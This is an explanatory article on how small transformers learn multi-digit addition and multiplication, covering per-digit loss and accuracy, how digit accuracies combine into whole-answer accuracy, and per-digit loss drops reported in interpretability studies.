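# How small transformers learn arithmetic digit by digit, and why whole-answer accuracy seems to jump

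## Arithmetic as a training task: digits, carries, loss and accuracy

Small transformers, scaled-down versions of the neural networks behind large language models, can learn to add and multiply from examples alone. Researchers like the task because every problem has one right answer, which they can check digit by digit or as a whole. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. Products in that set-up have eight digits, so its answers averaged six or seven correct digits. The model never got further, even after 60 passes through its training data. Models that do succeed go through a similar state, and their whole-answer accuracy climbs quickly from near zero once they get the remaining digits right. Most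 research on this subject is about how much of that climb comes from the learning and how much from the scoring.

### From a sum to a string of tokens

A transformer works on tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. For arithmetic, researchers usually make each digit its own token. Quirke and Barez (2023) did this in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, using a one-layer model and five-digit addition. The sum 54321 + 77779 = 132100 becomes 18 tokens: ten operand digits, the plus sign, the equals sign and six answer digits. The model receives everything through the equals sign and computes probabilities for the first answer digit. The chosen digit joins the sequence, and the model runs again to get the next one, until it reaches the units digit.

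Quirke and Barez write every answer with six digits, so the answer to 11111 + 22222 is written as 033333. The padding keeps each place of the answer at the same position in the sequence. The model trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit questions, so a low error on new questions can't come from memorised answers.

The arithmetic is the schoolbook kind. In each place, the two operand digits add up to the column sum. The carry, the amount that the next lower column passes up, goes on top. Then:

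digit = (column sum + incoming carry) mod 10

outgoing carry = ⌊(column sum + incoming carry) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps the remainder after division by ten, and the brackets round down. For 54321 + 77779 this gives:

| Place | Operand digits | Column sum | Incoming carry | Answer digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1, 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 2, 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3, 7 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
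| Thousands | 4, 7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 5, 7 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Leading | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits in the tens row sum to 9, which produces no carry by itself. The tens column passes a 1 upward only because it receives a 1 from the units. A carry that travels through one or more columns summing to 9 is called a carry cascade. The sum 445 + 555 = 1000 has a longer cascade, through both the tens and the hundreds.

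When two numbers are added, the carry never exceeds 1, since 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Multiplication produces larger carries because each column can add several products of digits. The hundreds column, for example, adds hundreds times units, tens times tens, and units times hundreds. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) reports carries as large as 30 in products of four-digit numbers.

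### Plain and reversed output

People add from the units upward, but a transformer that uses plain output writes its answer in the ordinary order, leading digit first. Its first prediction therefore depends on everything to the right. For example, 54321 + 45678 = 099999, while 54321 + 45679 = 100000, so changing one units digit in the question changes every digit of the answer. At the equals sign, the model has not yet written any lower digits from which it could infer a carry, so it has to work out internally whichever carries matter.

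*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes a lemma stating that when an algorithm outputs a sum from the highest digit down, it needs access to all the operand digits from its first output onward to be correct every time. On random operands, looking at only the highest columns works nearly as well. The highest column alone determines the leading digit unless its digits sum to 9, which happens in one problem out of ten. The two highest columns determine it in 99 out of 100.

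Reversed output puts the units digit first. Lee and colleagues write the answer to 128 + 367 = 495 as 594. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) train on sums of four numbers and write 1740 as 0471. A second lemma from Lee and colleagues states that, in this order, each output digit depends only on the digits in its own column and the carry from the next lower column.

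The carry never appears as a token, but for two operands it can be recovered from the sequence so far. A column sum of 10 or more always sends a carry, a sum of 8 or less never does, and a sum of 9 sends one exactly when the digit already written in that place is 0. Checking the neighbouring column is therefore enough to find the carry, however long the cascade. The lemmas describe what information a correct procedure needs. They don't establish which digits a transformer will learn first under either order, and training may find something else.

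### Loss and accuracy for a single digit

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) contrasts teacher forcing with ordinary generation. In training with teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer and learns to predict the next one. If the answer is 132100, it predicts the 2 after seeing 1 and 3, even if it would have written different digits itself. In generation, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

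This difference can shift the accuracy measured on a single digit, since a wrong early digit may derail a later one. It makes no difference to whole answers as long as the model always outputs its most probable digit: up to the first mistake the two sequences are identical, so a generated answer is fully right exactly when every teacher-forced prediction is right. (Zhao and colleagues instead sample digits at random according to the model's probabilities, slightly sharpened. A model that favours the right digit everywhere can then still get a sum wrong.)

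Training minimises cross-entropy loss. For one digit of one problem, this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct digit. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.693 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.303 when *p* is 0.1. Per-digit loss is the average of this loss over many problems for one place in the answer. Per-digit accuracy is the share of problems in which the model gets the digit in that place right.

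Loss and accuracy are hard to interpret without their chance levels, the values a model reaches when it has learned how often each digit occurs in a given place but not how the digit depends on the question. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, draw every operand digit independently and uniformly from 0 to 9. Every answer digit below the leading one is then also uniform, so the best uninformed prediction gives each digit a probability of 10%, for an accuracy of 10% and a loss of ln 10 = 2.303. The chance-level loss is the same for any balanced ten-way classification. Calvin University's *MNIST with PyTorch*, a course notebook on recognising handwritten digits, has students explain why the loss starts at about log(10). A freshly initialised arithmetic model tends to start a little higher because its vocabulary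 also includes symbols such as the plus sign. With the 15 tokens that Zhao and colleagues use for addition, a uniform prediction gives a loss of ln 15 = 2.708.

Unlike the other digits, the leading digit of a two-number sum can only be 0 or 1. For random operands, each appears almost exactly half the time, so chance is about 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. A model with a loss of 0.693 on this digit early in training has learned only that the digit is 0 or 1. The same loss on the tens digit would be progress, because a model gets it if it has narrowed ten candidates down to two and can't choose between them.

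Chance levels differ in other set-ups. The leading digit in a sum of four three-digit numbers runs from 0 to 3, but 1 and 2 together account for about 92% of random problems, so chance is about 46% accuracy and a loss of about 0.98. In multiplication, the units digit is unevenly distributed because 27 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits give a product ending in 0. Many experimenters also skew their training data on purpose. Quirke and Barez added carry cascades, and Satariyan and colleagues made problems with many carries more common. Either choice can shift the baseline somewhat.

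Papers also differ in what they plot. Zhao and colleagues plot the error rate for each digit (one minus accuracy), with 90% as the random level for the lower digits. Satariyan and colleagues plot ln(|predicted digit − true digit| + 1), which is smaller when the model predicts 4 for a true 5 than when it predicts 0, whereas per-digit accuracy counts both as wrong.

### Loss and accuracy for the whole answer

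The total loss is the mean of the per-digit losses over all answer positions. For five-digit addition at chance, it is (5 × 2.303 + 0.693) / 6, or about 2.03. Learning one ordinary digit perfectly lowers the total by 2.303 / 6 ≈ 0.38, while learning the leading digit perfectly lowers it by only 0.12. Quirke and Barez's five-digit model finished with a total loss of 0.009, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99.1% on the correct digit.

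Exact-match accuracy is the share of problems in which every answer digit is right, and it is what most readers mean by "accuracy". An answer with one wrong digit scores the same as an answer with six. Uniform guesses on five digits and a coin flip on the leading one would give a correct six-digit sum once in 200,000 tries on average. Exact-match accuracy is roughly the product of the digit accuracies, so a few weak digits are enough to keep it close to zero.

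Satariyan and colleagues tracked each digit of their multiplication models through training and found that a model at an intermediate score "is not 'halfway done'". It had solved several places cleanly and was still failing on a few. A whole-answer accuracy of 50% is therefore easy to misread as moderate skill on every digit.

### Loss drops, grokking and emergent abilities

A learning curve plots one of these measures against training time, usually counted in steps. Each step updates the model's weights once, using a small batch of problems. Qiu and colleagues plot their addition runs over 5,000 steps of 64 problems each. Loss curves often stay flat for a while and then fall steeply over a short stretch. This steep fall is a loss drop, which many papers call a phase change or phase transition.

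Neither a drop in loss nor a jump in exact match implies the other. Exact match can rise sharply while every digit improves gradually, because it counts an answer only if all its digits are correct. The loss on a single digit can also fall abruptly. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain that, because cross-entropy decreases with every small gain in the probability of the correct digit.

A model groks when its performance on test problems improves long after it has fitted its training problems. This requires a gap between training and test performance, which is only possible if the training set is small enough to memorise. Quirke and Barez generate new problems at every step, so sums almost never repeat and the model has no fixed set to memorise. Training loss and test loss then move together. The loss on individual digits still falls steeply, so steep drops in loss do not require grokking.

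The term "emergent ability" is used in research on large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it but larger ones have it. They conclude that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance.

Plots of accuracy against model scale, which mostly means the amount of computation spent on training, show a separate model at each point. A learning curve follows one model through training. Lee and colleagues instead vary the number of training examples and train a separate model for each point. With reversed output, their three-digit addition goes from failure to near-perfect accuracy somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. All of these plots can show a flat stretch and then a sharp rise, and papers have used "phase transition" for all of them.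 A sharp rise along one axis doesn't establish a sharp rise along another, so the 2023 claim that the jumps over model size are an effect of the metric needs evidence from models of different sizes as well as from learning curves.

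## How digit accuracies combine into whole-answer accuracy

Exact-match accuracy is roughly the product of the digit accuracies. How close this approximation is depends on whether a model's mistakes on different digits fall in the same problems. It is easiest to understand as a simplification of an exact product.

### The product rule

A model that writes an answer digit by digit gives each digit a probability that depends on the question and on the digits already in place. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For 54321 + 77779 = 132100 in plain output:

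P(132100) = P(1) × P(3 after 1) × P(2 after 13) × P(1 after 132) × P(0 after 1321) × P(0 after 13210)

This holds for any model and any problem, however strongly the digits depend on one another. Each factor is also the probability that the model assigns under teacher forcing, so logarithms turn the product into a sum of losses: −ln P(answer) is the six digit losses added up, and P(answer) = exp(−6 × mean loss on that problem). The final total loss of 0.009 that Quirke and Barez reached gives exp(−0.054), or about 0.947. An average of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average, so if that model drew its digits at random from its own probabilities, it would get at least about 94.7% of whole sums right. (That figure and the other worked numbers below are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements from any paper.)

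Multiplying the average digit accuracies can give the wrong whole-answer accuracy when problems vary in difficulty, because the mean of a product is not generally the product of the means. Suppose answers have six digits, and the model gives every correct digit a probability of 1 on the easy half of the problems and 0.5 on the hard half. Each digit's average accuracy is then 0.75, and 0.75 to the sixth power is about 0.18. But the model gets all of the easy half right and 1 in 64 of the hard half, so its whole-answer accuracy is about 0.51. The two figures differ even though the digits are independent within each problem.

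For a model that always outputs its most probable digit, exact-match accuracy is also the share of problems with the leading digit right, times the share of *those* with the next digit right, and so on down to the units. Per-digit accuracies can replace these conditional shares only if errors are independent, meaning that getting the earlier digits right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. If errors are independent and each of *L* digits has the same accuracy *p*, exact-match accuracy is *p* to the power *L*.

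*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) combines this simplified product with a smooth power law for loss against model size to argue that sudden jumps over model size come from the scoring. A footnote says the independence assumption "is not true" but defends the approximation on the grounds that its curves look like the published ones. The appendix says a constant error rate across tokens is "empirically false", and it leaves out answers that are too long or too short. It then derives the formula through the expected logarithm of accuracy, a step it admits isn't rigorous. That step doesn't really work, since the logarithm of a wrong answer's score is minus infinity, and it isn't needed, since independence and a constant error rate give the formula directly. The formula therefore depends on those two assumptions, and arithmetic breaks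 both, because models learn different digits at different times and a single missed carry can make several digits wrong together.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

Two limits hold whatever the pattern of errors. A fully correct answer needs the weakest digit to be correct, so exact match can't exceed the lowest per-digit accuracy. And every wrong answer contains at least one wrong digit, so the share of wrong answers can't exceed the digit error rates added together:

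1 − (sum of the digit error rates) ≤ exact match ≤ lowest digit accuracy

These limits widen as digit accuracy falls. With six digits at 99% each, exact match lies between 0.94 and 0.99. At 90% each, it lies between 0.40 and 0.90. At 80%, the lower limit falls below zero, so exact match could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80. For most of training, then, digit accuracies alone allow a wide range of exact-match values, and narrowing it requires some knowledge of how the errors are distributed across answers.

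### When every digit improves together

In the simplest case, all digits have the same accuracy at any point in training, and their errors are independent. The table gives exact-match accuracy for answers of three lengths.

| Accuracy on every digit | 3 digits | 6 digits | 12 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
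| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For a six-digit answer, raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 60% adds three percentage points to whole-answer accuracy, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 47. Whole-answer accuracy reaches 50% only when per-digit accuracy is at least 89%, or 94% for a twelve-digit answer.

Exact match rises later than digit accuracy, but how steeply it rises depends on how digit accuracy approaches 100%. For a six-digit answer, if digit accuracy climbed in a straight line to 100% and then stopped, exact match would be six times as steep as the digit curve at the end of the climb. If digit accuracy followed an S-shaped curve from 10% to 100%, exact match would be only about one and a half times as steep at its steepest point. If the digit error shrank by a constant proportion per step, exact match would never be as steep as the digit curve was at the start. It would still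 rise later, reaching 50% after 2.1 time constants, while digit accuracy would be halfway from 10% to 100% after 0.7.

Smooth improvement on every digit can leave whole-answer accuracy near zero for a long time, then make its eventual rise look abrupt by comparison. A near-vertical rise requires digit accuracy to still be climbing fast when it is already close to 100%, even for very long answers.

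### When digits come one at a time

Now suppose that each of the six digits jumps from 10% to 100% accuracy, at points spread out over training. We can then safely assume that successes on different digits are independent. The lower digits of a random sum are uniform and independent of each other, so blind guesses at them succeed independently.

| Digits not yet learned | Mean digit accuracy | Exact match | Exact match if all six digits had the mean accuracy |
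|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Each newly learned digit multiplies exact match by ten. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a staircase with equal steps. On the usual linear scale the first five digits together lift it from 0 to 0.1, the sixth lifts it from 0.1 to 1, and the whole thing looks like one late jump. The order in which the model learns the digits makes no difference to this. The last digit sets the date. (In a real two-number sum the leading digit starts at about 50%, so learning it only doubles exact match. If a model happened to learn it last, exact match would wait at 0.5.)

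The last digit the model learns also determines how steeply exact match rises. Once the other five are at 100%, exact match equals the accuracy of the remaining digit. If that digit takes 10,000 steps to go from 10% to 100%, so does exact match. All-or-nothing scoring explains why exact match stays flat for so long and rises late, but the abruptness of the rise must come from how quickly the model learns that digit.

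The table includes the last column because papers often report one average accuracy for all digits. For a given average, the product of the digit accuracies is largest when all digits are equally accurate, so an average of 0.85 could mean that 38% of whole answers are right, or 10%.

The multiplication model that Bai and colleagues trained by ordinary fine-tuning is an example of uneven digit accuracy. It got 81% of digits right. If the digits had been equally accurate and independent, 19% of its whole answers would have been correct, but only about 1% were. Its loss fell close to zero on the units, tens and leading digits, and later came down on the hundreds digit too. On the four places from the thousands to the millions, it levelled off at a high value. Multiplying the eight digit accuracies together gives a low result when four of them are low, even if the other four are high.

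### When errors coincide, and when they avoid each other

If each of six digits has a 5% error rate, mean digit accuracy is 95%, but exact match depends on how the errors are distributed across problems. If the errors are independent, exact match is 0.735. If they always occur in the same problems, it is 0.95, because the other 95% of problems have no errors. If no two errors occur in the same problem, 30% of the answers are wrong and exact match is 0.70. The last two values are the upper and lower bounds given above.

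In addition, carry cascades tend to concentrate digit errors in the same problems. Suppose a model adds every column correctly and adds a carry whenever the next lower column sums to 10 or more, but has never learned to pass a carry through a column that sums to 9. Given 99999 + 00001, an example from Quirke and Barez, it gets the units and tens digits right. But the tens column and every column above it sum to 9, so the model carries nothing out of them. It answers 099900 instead of 100000, getting four digits wrong because of one missing rule. On their shorter example, 445 + 555 = 1000, the same model would write 0900, with two digits wrong.

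How much this matters depends on the test problems. On random five-digit sums, the imaginary model gets the hundreds digit wrong in 4.5% of problems and each of the three higher digits wrong in about 5%. When one digit is wrong for this reason, the next higher digit is wrong 10% of the time, double the usual rate. But long cascades are rare in random problems, so exact match is 82.6%, close to the 81.9% product of the digit accuracies. The gap is much larger when the test set has many cascades. If 20% of the problems were like 99999 + 00001 and the rest had no cascade, four digits would each be 80% accurate. The product of their accuracies would be 41%, but exact match would be 80%. Experimenters do add cascades on purpose, so an exact-match score can be compared with digit accuracies only if both come from the same mix of problems.

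Evidence from trained models also suggests that digit errors are not independent. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the model's answers from the true sums at several stages of training and found that the differences clustered around zero in a roughly bell-shaped curve that narrowed as training went on. This is partly because their models learn the higher digits first, and an answer with the right thousands and hundreds digits can't be far off. But they argue that the pattern is stronger than unrelated mistakes on separate tokens would produce. A model that is nearly right about the number will make linked mistakes in the digits. For example, if the true sum is 1998 and the model answers 2001, it is off by three and has every digit wrong.

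Errors can also be spread more evenly across answers than if they were independent. In the multiplication model of Bai and colleagues, an 81% digit accuracy means about one and a half wrong digits per product. If errors were independent and every digit were at least as accurate as a blind guess, nearly 4% of products would be fully correct even with the least favorable split of errors among the eight digit positions. In fact, about 1% were. Taken at face value, the two accuracies imply that the mistakes were spread over nearly all the products instead of concentrated in the hard ones.

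### What a small test set can't resolve

The lower steps of the staircase are visible only with a large enough test set. On a test of 1,000 problems, scores are multiples of 0.001. If the true exact-match accuracy is 0.0001, the score will be 0 in nine tests out of ten, and even at 0.001 it will be 0 in more than a third of them. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, the number of problems must be about 3 divided by the accuracy. That is 3,000 problems at 0.001, 30,000 at 0.0001, and three million at 0.000001, where the model has not yet learned any digit. A model that has learned one digit and a model that has learned two will therefore usually both score zero on a test of ordinary size. A logarithmic plot doesn't help, because zero can't be shown on a logarithmic axis.

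Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps to the choice of metric, too few large models, and tests too small to measure low accuracies. They note that a test with *N* problems of *L* tokens each measures the per-token error rate in steps of 1/(*NL*), which is finer than the 1/*N* steps of exact match. The bigger difference is in the size of the accuracies being measured. Per-digit accuracy on an unlearned digit is around 0.10, which a test of 1,000 problems can estimate to within about two percentage points. Exact match at the same point in training may be a thousand times smaller than the smallest nonzero score that test can give.

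The same problem arises outside arithmetic. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that on hard reasoning tasks, small models and early checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training) can all have indistinguishable accuracies, so there is no ranking to extrapolate. They feed the model an expert's written solution and record, at each token, the probability the model gave the expert's next token, that token's rank among the model's predictions, and the model's uncertainty. This is like measuring each digit under teacher forcing. During training, these measures followed smooth power laws, and forecasts based on them across an 18-fold increase in compute had roughly half the error of the alternatives.

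Their other results show that a smooth measure isn't necessarily a good one. Across 18 reasoning models, the ordinary loss on general web text had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 with benchmark accuracy. A single well-chosen token-level measure reached 0.54, and a trained combination of such measures reached 0.81. A smooth curve is easy to extrapolate, but it must also measure something that matters for the final answer. Digit accuracy does so in addition problems, because the answer is made up of those digits.

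### Stretched and squeezed time axes

How sudden a rise looks also depends on the horizontal axis, since a linear axis makes early rises look abrupt and a logarithmic axis does the same to late ones. In a run of 100,000 steps, a rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000 takes up 1% of a linear axis and looks vertical, but it takes up 7.5% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 10. A rise between steps 50,000 and 100,000 takes up half of the linear axis but only 7.5% of the logarithmic one.

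Two runs by Zhao and colleagues show how much the choice of a linear or logarithmic axis affects the apparent gap between learning one digit and the next. With plain output, their model learned the tens digit at around 25,000 steps and the units digit at around 40,000. When they replaced the hundreds digit of every training answer with a random digit, the times became about 125,000 and 200,000. The gap grew from 15,000 steps to 75,000, but it has the same width on a logarithmic axis because the ratio between the two times is 1.6 in both runs.

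Linear and logarithmic horizontal axes are both valid, but a claim that a skill appeared "suddenly" should come with the number of training steps it took and a comparison, such as the length of the plateau before it. Plots over model size almost always have a logarithmic horizontal axis. Schaeffer and colleagues use one for their own sharp-looking curves, with accuracy on a linear scale.

### The threshold inside each digit

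Per-digit accuracy is less abrupt than exact match, but it also has a threshold. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable digit, a digit counts as right when the correct candidate is more probable than each of the other nine, no matter by how much. Suppose that in every problem a model gives the correct tens digit a probability of 0.49 and one wrong digit 0.51. Its accuracy on the tens digit is 0%. If 0.02 of probability moves from the wrong digit to the correct one, accuracy rises to 100%, while the loss on that digit falls only from 0.71 to 0.67.

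With ten candidates the effect can be more extreme. A model that gave the correct digit a probability of 0.109 everywhere and each of the nine others 0.099 would have a loss of 2.22 on every digit, barely below the chance level of 2.30. Its exact match would still be 100% under greedy decoding. If it sampled its digits instead, it would get a whole six-digit answer right less than twice in a million tries. In practice, the correct digit's lead over the others varies from problem to problem, so accuracy rises more gradually. Still, an abrupt rise in one digit's accuracy is weaker evidence of abrupt learning than an abrupt drop in its loss.

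One can check for this by scoring the same model in more than one way. Zhao and colleagues normally use random sampling, which makes accuracy close to the average probability of the correct digit. They repeated the addition runs with greedy decoding and got similar digit curves in the same order, so the greedy threshold doesn't cause the staggering of digits in their models.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhilin Zhao (2026; not the first author of *Shattered Compositionality*) describes the general pattern using a hidden score that rises smoothly with scale and a benchmark that reports only whether the score has passed a threshold. The reported curve can jump even though the hidden score rises smoothly. He recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible. He also recommends separating easy problems from hard ones, because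 results on a mixture can look flat and then rise suddenly even when each group has a curve that is easier to interpret. For addition, that means at least separating problems with carry cascades from those without.

He also argues that a sharp jump in the score doesn't settle whether the model itself changed, since a scoring threshold and a real change inside the model can occur together. In the staggered-digit example above, the changes in the model are all real, but the scoring hides five of them.

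### Product and average

A product is sensitive to all this and an average is not. The expected number of wrong digits in an answer is the sum of the digit error rates, and this is true whether errors coincide, avoid each other or ignore each other. Schaeffer and colleagues rely on this kind of measure when they re-score GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn the model's answer into the right one. In their simplified model it comes to *L* times the per-token error rate. (Their appendix has *L* times one minus the error rate at this point, which is a slip. The main text has it right.)

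Average digit accuracy still depends on how the digits are compared. Zhao and colleagues compare them place by place, after padding short answers with zeros on the left. If the right answer is 1740 and the model writes 174, the padded answer is 0174 and all four places are wrong, but the edit distance is only 1 because one zero is missing. Set-ups that always pad answers to a fixed length, as Quirke and Barez do, mostly avoid this discrepancy.

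The total loss is also an average over the six answer digits. If the model did equally well on every problem, the natural logarithm of the whole-answer probability would be minus six times the total loss. Exact match on a logarithmic scale would then rise in steps that match the drops in total loss. Each ordinary digit the model learns lowers the total loss by 0.38 and multiplies the chance of a right answer by ten. The total loss curve has six similar steps, but a linear plot of exact match clearly shows only the last.

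Suppose a model learns a six-digit answer one digit at a time, one every 1,000 steps, with the last learned at step 6,000. Halfway through, mean digit accuracy is 55% and exact match is 0.1%. At step 5,500 they are 85% and 10%, and shortly after step 6,000 both are 100%. Mean digit accuracy seems to improve gradually because it averages six staggered curves, while exact match seems to jump because it is their product. Neither metric shows how fast any single digit improved. If each digit took the full 1,000 steps to learn, the average would be a straight line. If each took 50 steps, the average would rise like a staircase, but a little noise or a longer answer would blur it into nearly the same line. Telling these cases apart requires the loss of each digit separately.

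## Separate loss drops for separate digits in addition

In a 2022 blog post, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum described training a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. Its total loss fell in a series of small bumps. When they separated the losses on the six answer digits, they found that each digit's loss dropped at a different point in training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the details in an appendix. That paper is mainly about addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113 the way hours do at 12.

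### Six answer digits, six drops

The model received new random problems in every batch, so its training and test losses coincided. The loss on the leading digit started to fall at about step 150. The loss on the ten-thousands digit fell at around step 270, but the end of the leading digit's drop hides this in the total loss, which shows no separate bump there.

It is hard to say how steep these drops were, because Nanda and colleagues give approximate times for two of the six and no durations. Readers have to judge the steepness by eye from the plotted curves.

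The order of the drops was also "not stable between runs", according to a passage from the 2022 post quoted in the hackathon paper *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023). The leading digit and the ten-thousands digit tended to come first. The passage doesn't give the number of runs or how often the order changed. If one digit comes before another in some runs and after it in others, the model can learn either one without having learned the other first.

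Nanda and Lieberum numbered the answer digits from the left, starting at zero, but Quirke took digit zero to be the units digit. On that reading, the learning order made sense, because the units digit never needs a carry and should be learned first, while each higher digit should have to wait for the carry from the digit below. With the correct numbering, the order is nearly the reverse of the one he was explaining, and more puzzling, because the units digit was not usually among the first learned.

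The post also reports that a model adding 15-digit numbers had 16 separate drops, one for each answer digit. Quirke explained the 16 drops differently. He proposed one shared drop, when all the digits learn to add their own columns, followed by 15 more as the model learns to handle carries. A shared drop would appear in every digit's loss curve at about the same time, but in the five-digit model the losses for the leading digit and the ten-thousands digit fell about 120 steps apart. Quirke presented his account as a hypothesis and ran no experiments on it.

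### The same task with 700 examples

Nanda and colleagues then trained a model on the same task with only 700 problems. The training and test losses diverged, and a sharp drop in loss followed, so the model grokked addition. They found the same contrast on two non-arithmetic tasks, one of which was predicting how a repeated sequence of random tokens continues. Both models grokked when trained on 512 fixed examples, but not when given fresh data at every step.

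Seven hundred problems are only about one in 14 million of all the possible ones, but they are a fairly large sample compared with the number of rules the model has to learn. Each column has only 100 possible pairs of digits. In 700 random problems, each pair appears about seven times in each column, and on average fewer than one of the 500 combinations of pair and column is missing. In every column above the units, about 30 problems also require passing a carry through a sum of 9.

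For this run, Nanda and colleagues plotted only the loss on the whole answer, so the plot doesn't show whether the six digits grokked one at a time.

### Per-digit curves for 5, 10 and 15 digits

Quirke and Barez followed up on the unexplained differences between the digits. Their one-layer models had three attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the sequence to another. Models with two or four heads also trained successfully, but they chose three because the attention patterns were easiest to interpret.

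The paper gives three different figures for the amount of training data: 1.8 million problems in the main text, about 1.5 million in an appendix, and 5,000 batches of 64, or 320,000 problems, in a table of results. All three are a tiny fraction of the possible problems, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about how long the models trained. The per-digit curves in the appendix cover only the first 1,500 batches, which the paper calls epochs.

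Quirke and Barez report that in the five-digit model, the leading digit "is learnt much more quickly than other digits". Part of that gap comes from plotting raw loss, which starts at a chance level of 0.693 for the leading digit and 2.303 for an ordinary digit. If both losses shrank by the same proportion at every step, the leading digit's loss would reach 0.1 after 1.9 time constants and the ordinary digit's after 3.1, even though the model was learning both equally fast. Dividing each digit's loss by its chance level would give a fairer comparison. This problem has less effect on the times that Nanda and colleagues give, because they mark when the drops occur, not when a loss crosses a fixed value.

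The loss on the ten-thousands digit started lower than the losses on the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, and it stayed lower. The same difference appeared with other random seeds and in models that added 10-digit and 15-digit numbers. Quirke and Barez suspect that the model spends more computation on this digit, since all three heads are active at the equals sign, before the model has written anything. They say they have not worked out the details. Their curves match the tendency in the 2022 post for the two highest places to be learned first.

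After training, the per-digit losses in the five-digit model were below 0.001 on the leading and ten-thousands digits, 0.003 on the thousands, 0.008 on the hundreds, 0.046 on the tens and 0.001 on the units. More than three-quarters of the remaining loss was on the tens digit. Carry chain length can't explain this, because the tens digit only receives a carry directly from the units.

The longer models add two things. They took longer to reach any given loss, and they finished with a higher one: 0.009 for five digits, 0.011 for ten and 0.031 for fifteen. These are averages over the answer digits, which makes the longer sums look better than they are. A 15-digit sum has 16 answer digits, so the average loss on a whole answer is 16 × 0.031, or about 0.50. If the models sampled their digits, the product rule would guarantee at least 89% of whole sums right for ten digits and 61% for fifteen,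 against about 95% for five. The average loss rose a little more than threefold between five and fifteen digits, while the guaranteed share of correct answers fell by a third. (Quirke and Barez measured these losses on training data with extra carry cascades, so the figures apply to that mix and not to random sums.)

### What "semi-independently" rests on

Quirke and Barez conclude that the model "trains each digit semi-independently" because the digits' losses fall at different times and level off at different heights. They didn't measure how much learning one digit affected another. Separate curves don't settle this, because a model that could learn the hundreds digit only after the tens digit would also show separate drops, one after the other. Nanda and Lieberum saw the digits' losses drop in an unstable order, which is better evidence against that kind of dependence than any single set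 of curves could be.

The digits are only semi-independent because of carries. A model can learn to add the two digits in a column without knowing anything about the other columns, but using a carry requires information from the column to the right. Quirke's comparison, which the later paper keeps, is a jigsaw in which each person has one piece. Nobody knows the whole picture, and people place their pieces once a neighbouring piece is on the table, so many can work at once but some have to wait. The digits also share weights, so a change that helps one can help or hurt another.

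The evidence from the finished model is stronger. Quirke and Barez switched off all the attention heads at one position in the sequence, ran a little over 160 test questions, and recorded which answer digits came out wrong. With the heads off at the equals sign, 47 answers were wrong in the leading digit alone, and the next most common pattern of errors occurred seven times. With the heads off one position later, 97 answers were wrong in the ten-thousands digit alone, and the next most common pattern again occurred seven times. At each of the six positions that matter, the errors were concentrated in a single answer digit.

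We would expect a network that learned the digits separately to compute each one at its own position, but a network that learned all six computations at the same time could do so too. Quirke and Barez trained another model from a different seed, with a different optimiser and a plus sign in front of each answer, and found essentially the same algorithm. This suggests that the end result is repeatable, but it gives little evidence of how the model learned it.

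### One transition in three-digit models

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, describes a rather different learning curve. The encoder-only models read the question followed by three equals signs and filled in all three answer digits at once, so no digit could depend on one already written. Kruthoff kept every sum below 1,000, which leaves 500,500 possible problems, and trained on 30% of them from six random initialisations.

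In the one-layer models, loss and accuracy suddenly improved together, just as the overall size of the weights bounced. Attention reorganised at the same time, so that answer positions drew on the two operand digits in their own column. None of the one-layer models became perfect at three-digit addition. Two-layer models did, and their attention pattern formed very early. Their test loss had one kink and then a long, steady exponential decay.

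The contrast with the five-digit models is smaller than it first appears. Kruthoff notes that the attention pattern can switch separately in each head, and shows the attention pattern for one run at epochs 50, 200 and 400, with a distinct pattern after each transition. So what looks like a single transition in the overall loss may involve more than one change inside the model.

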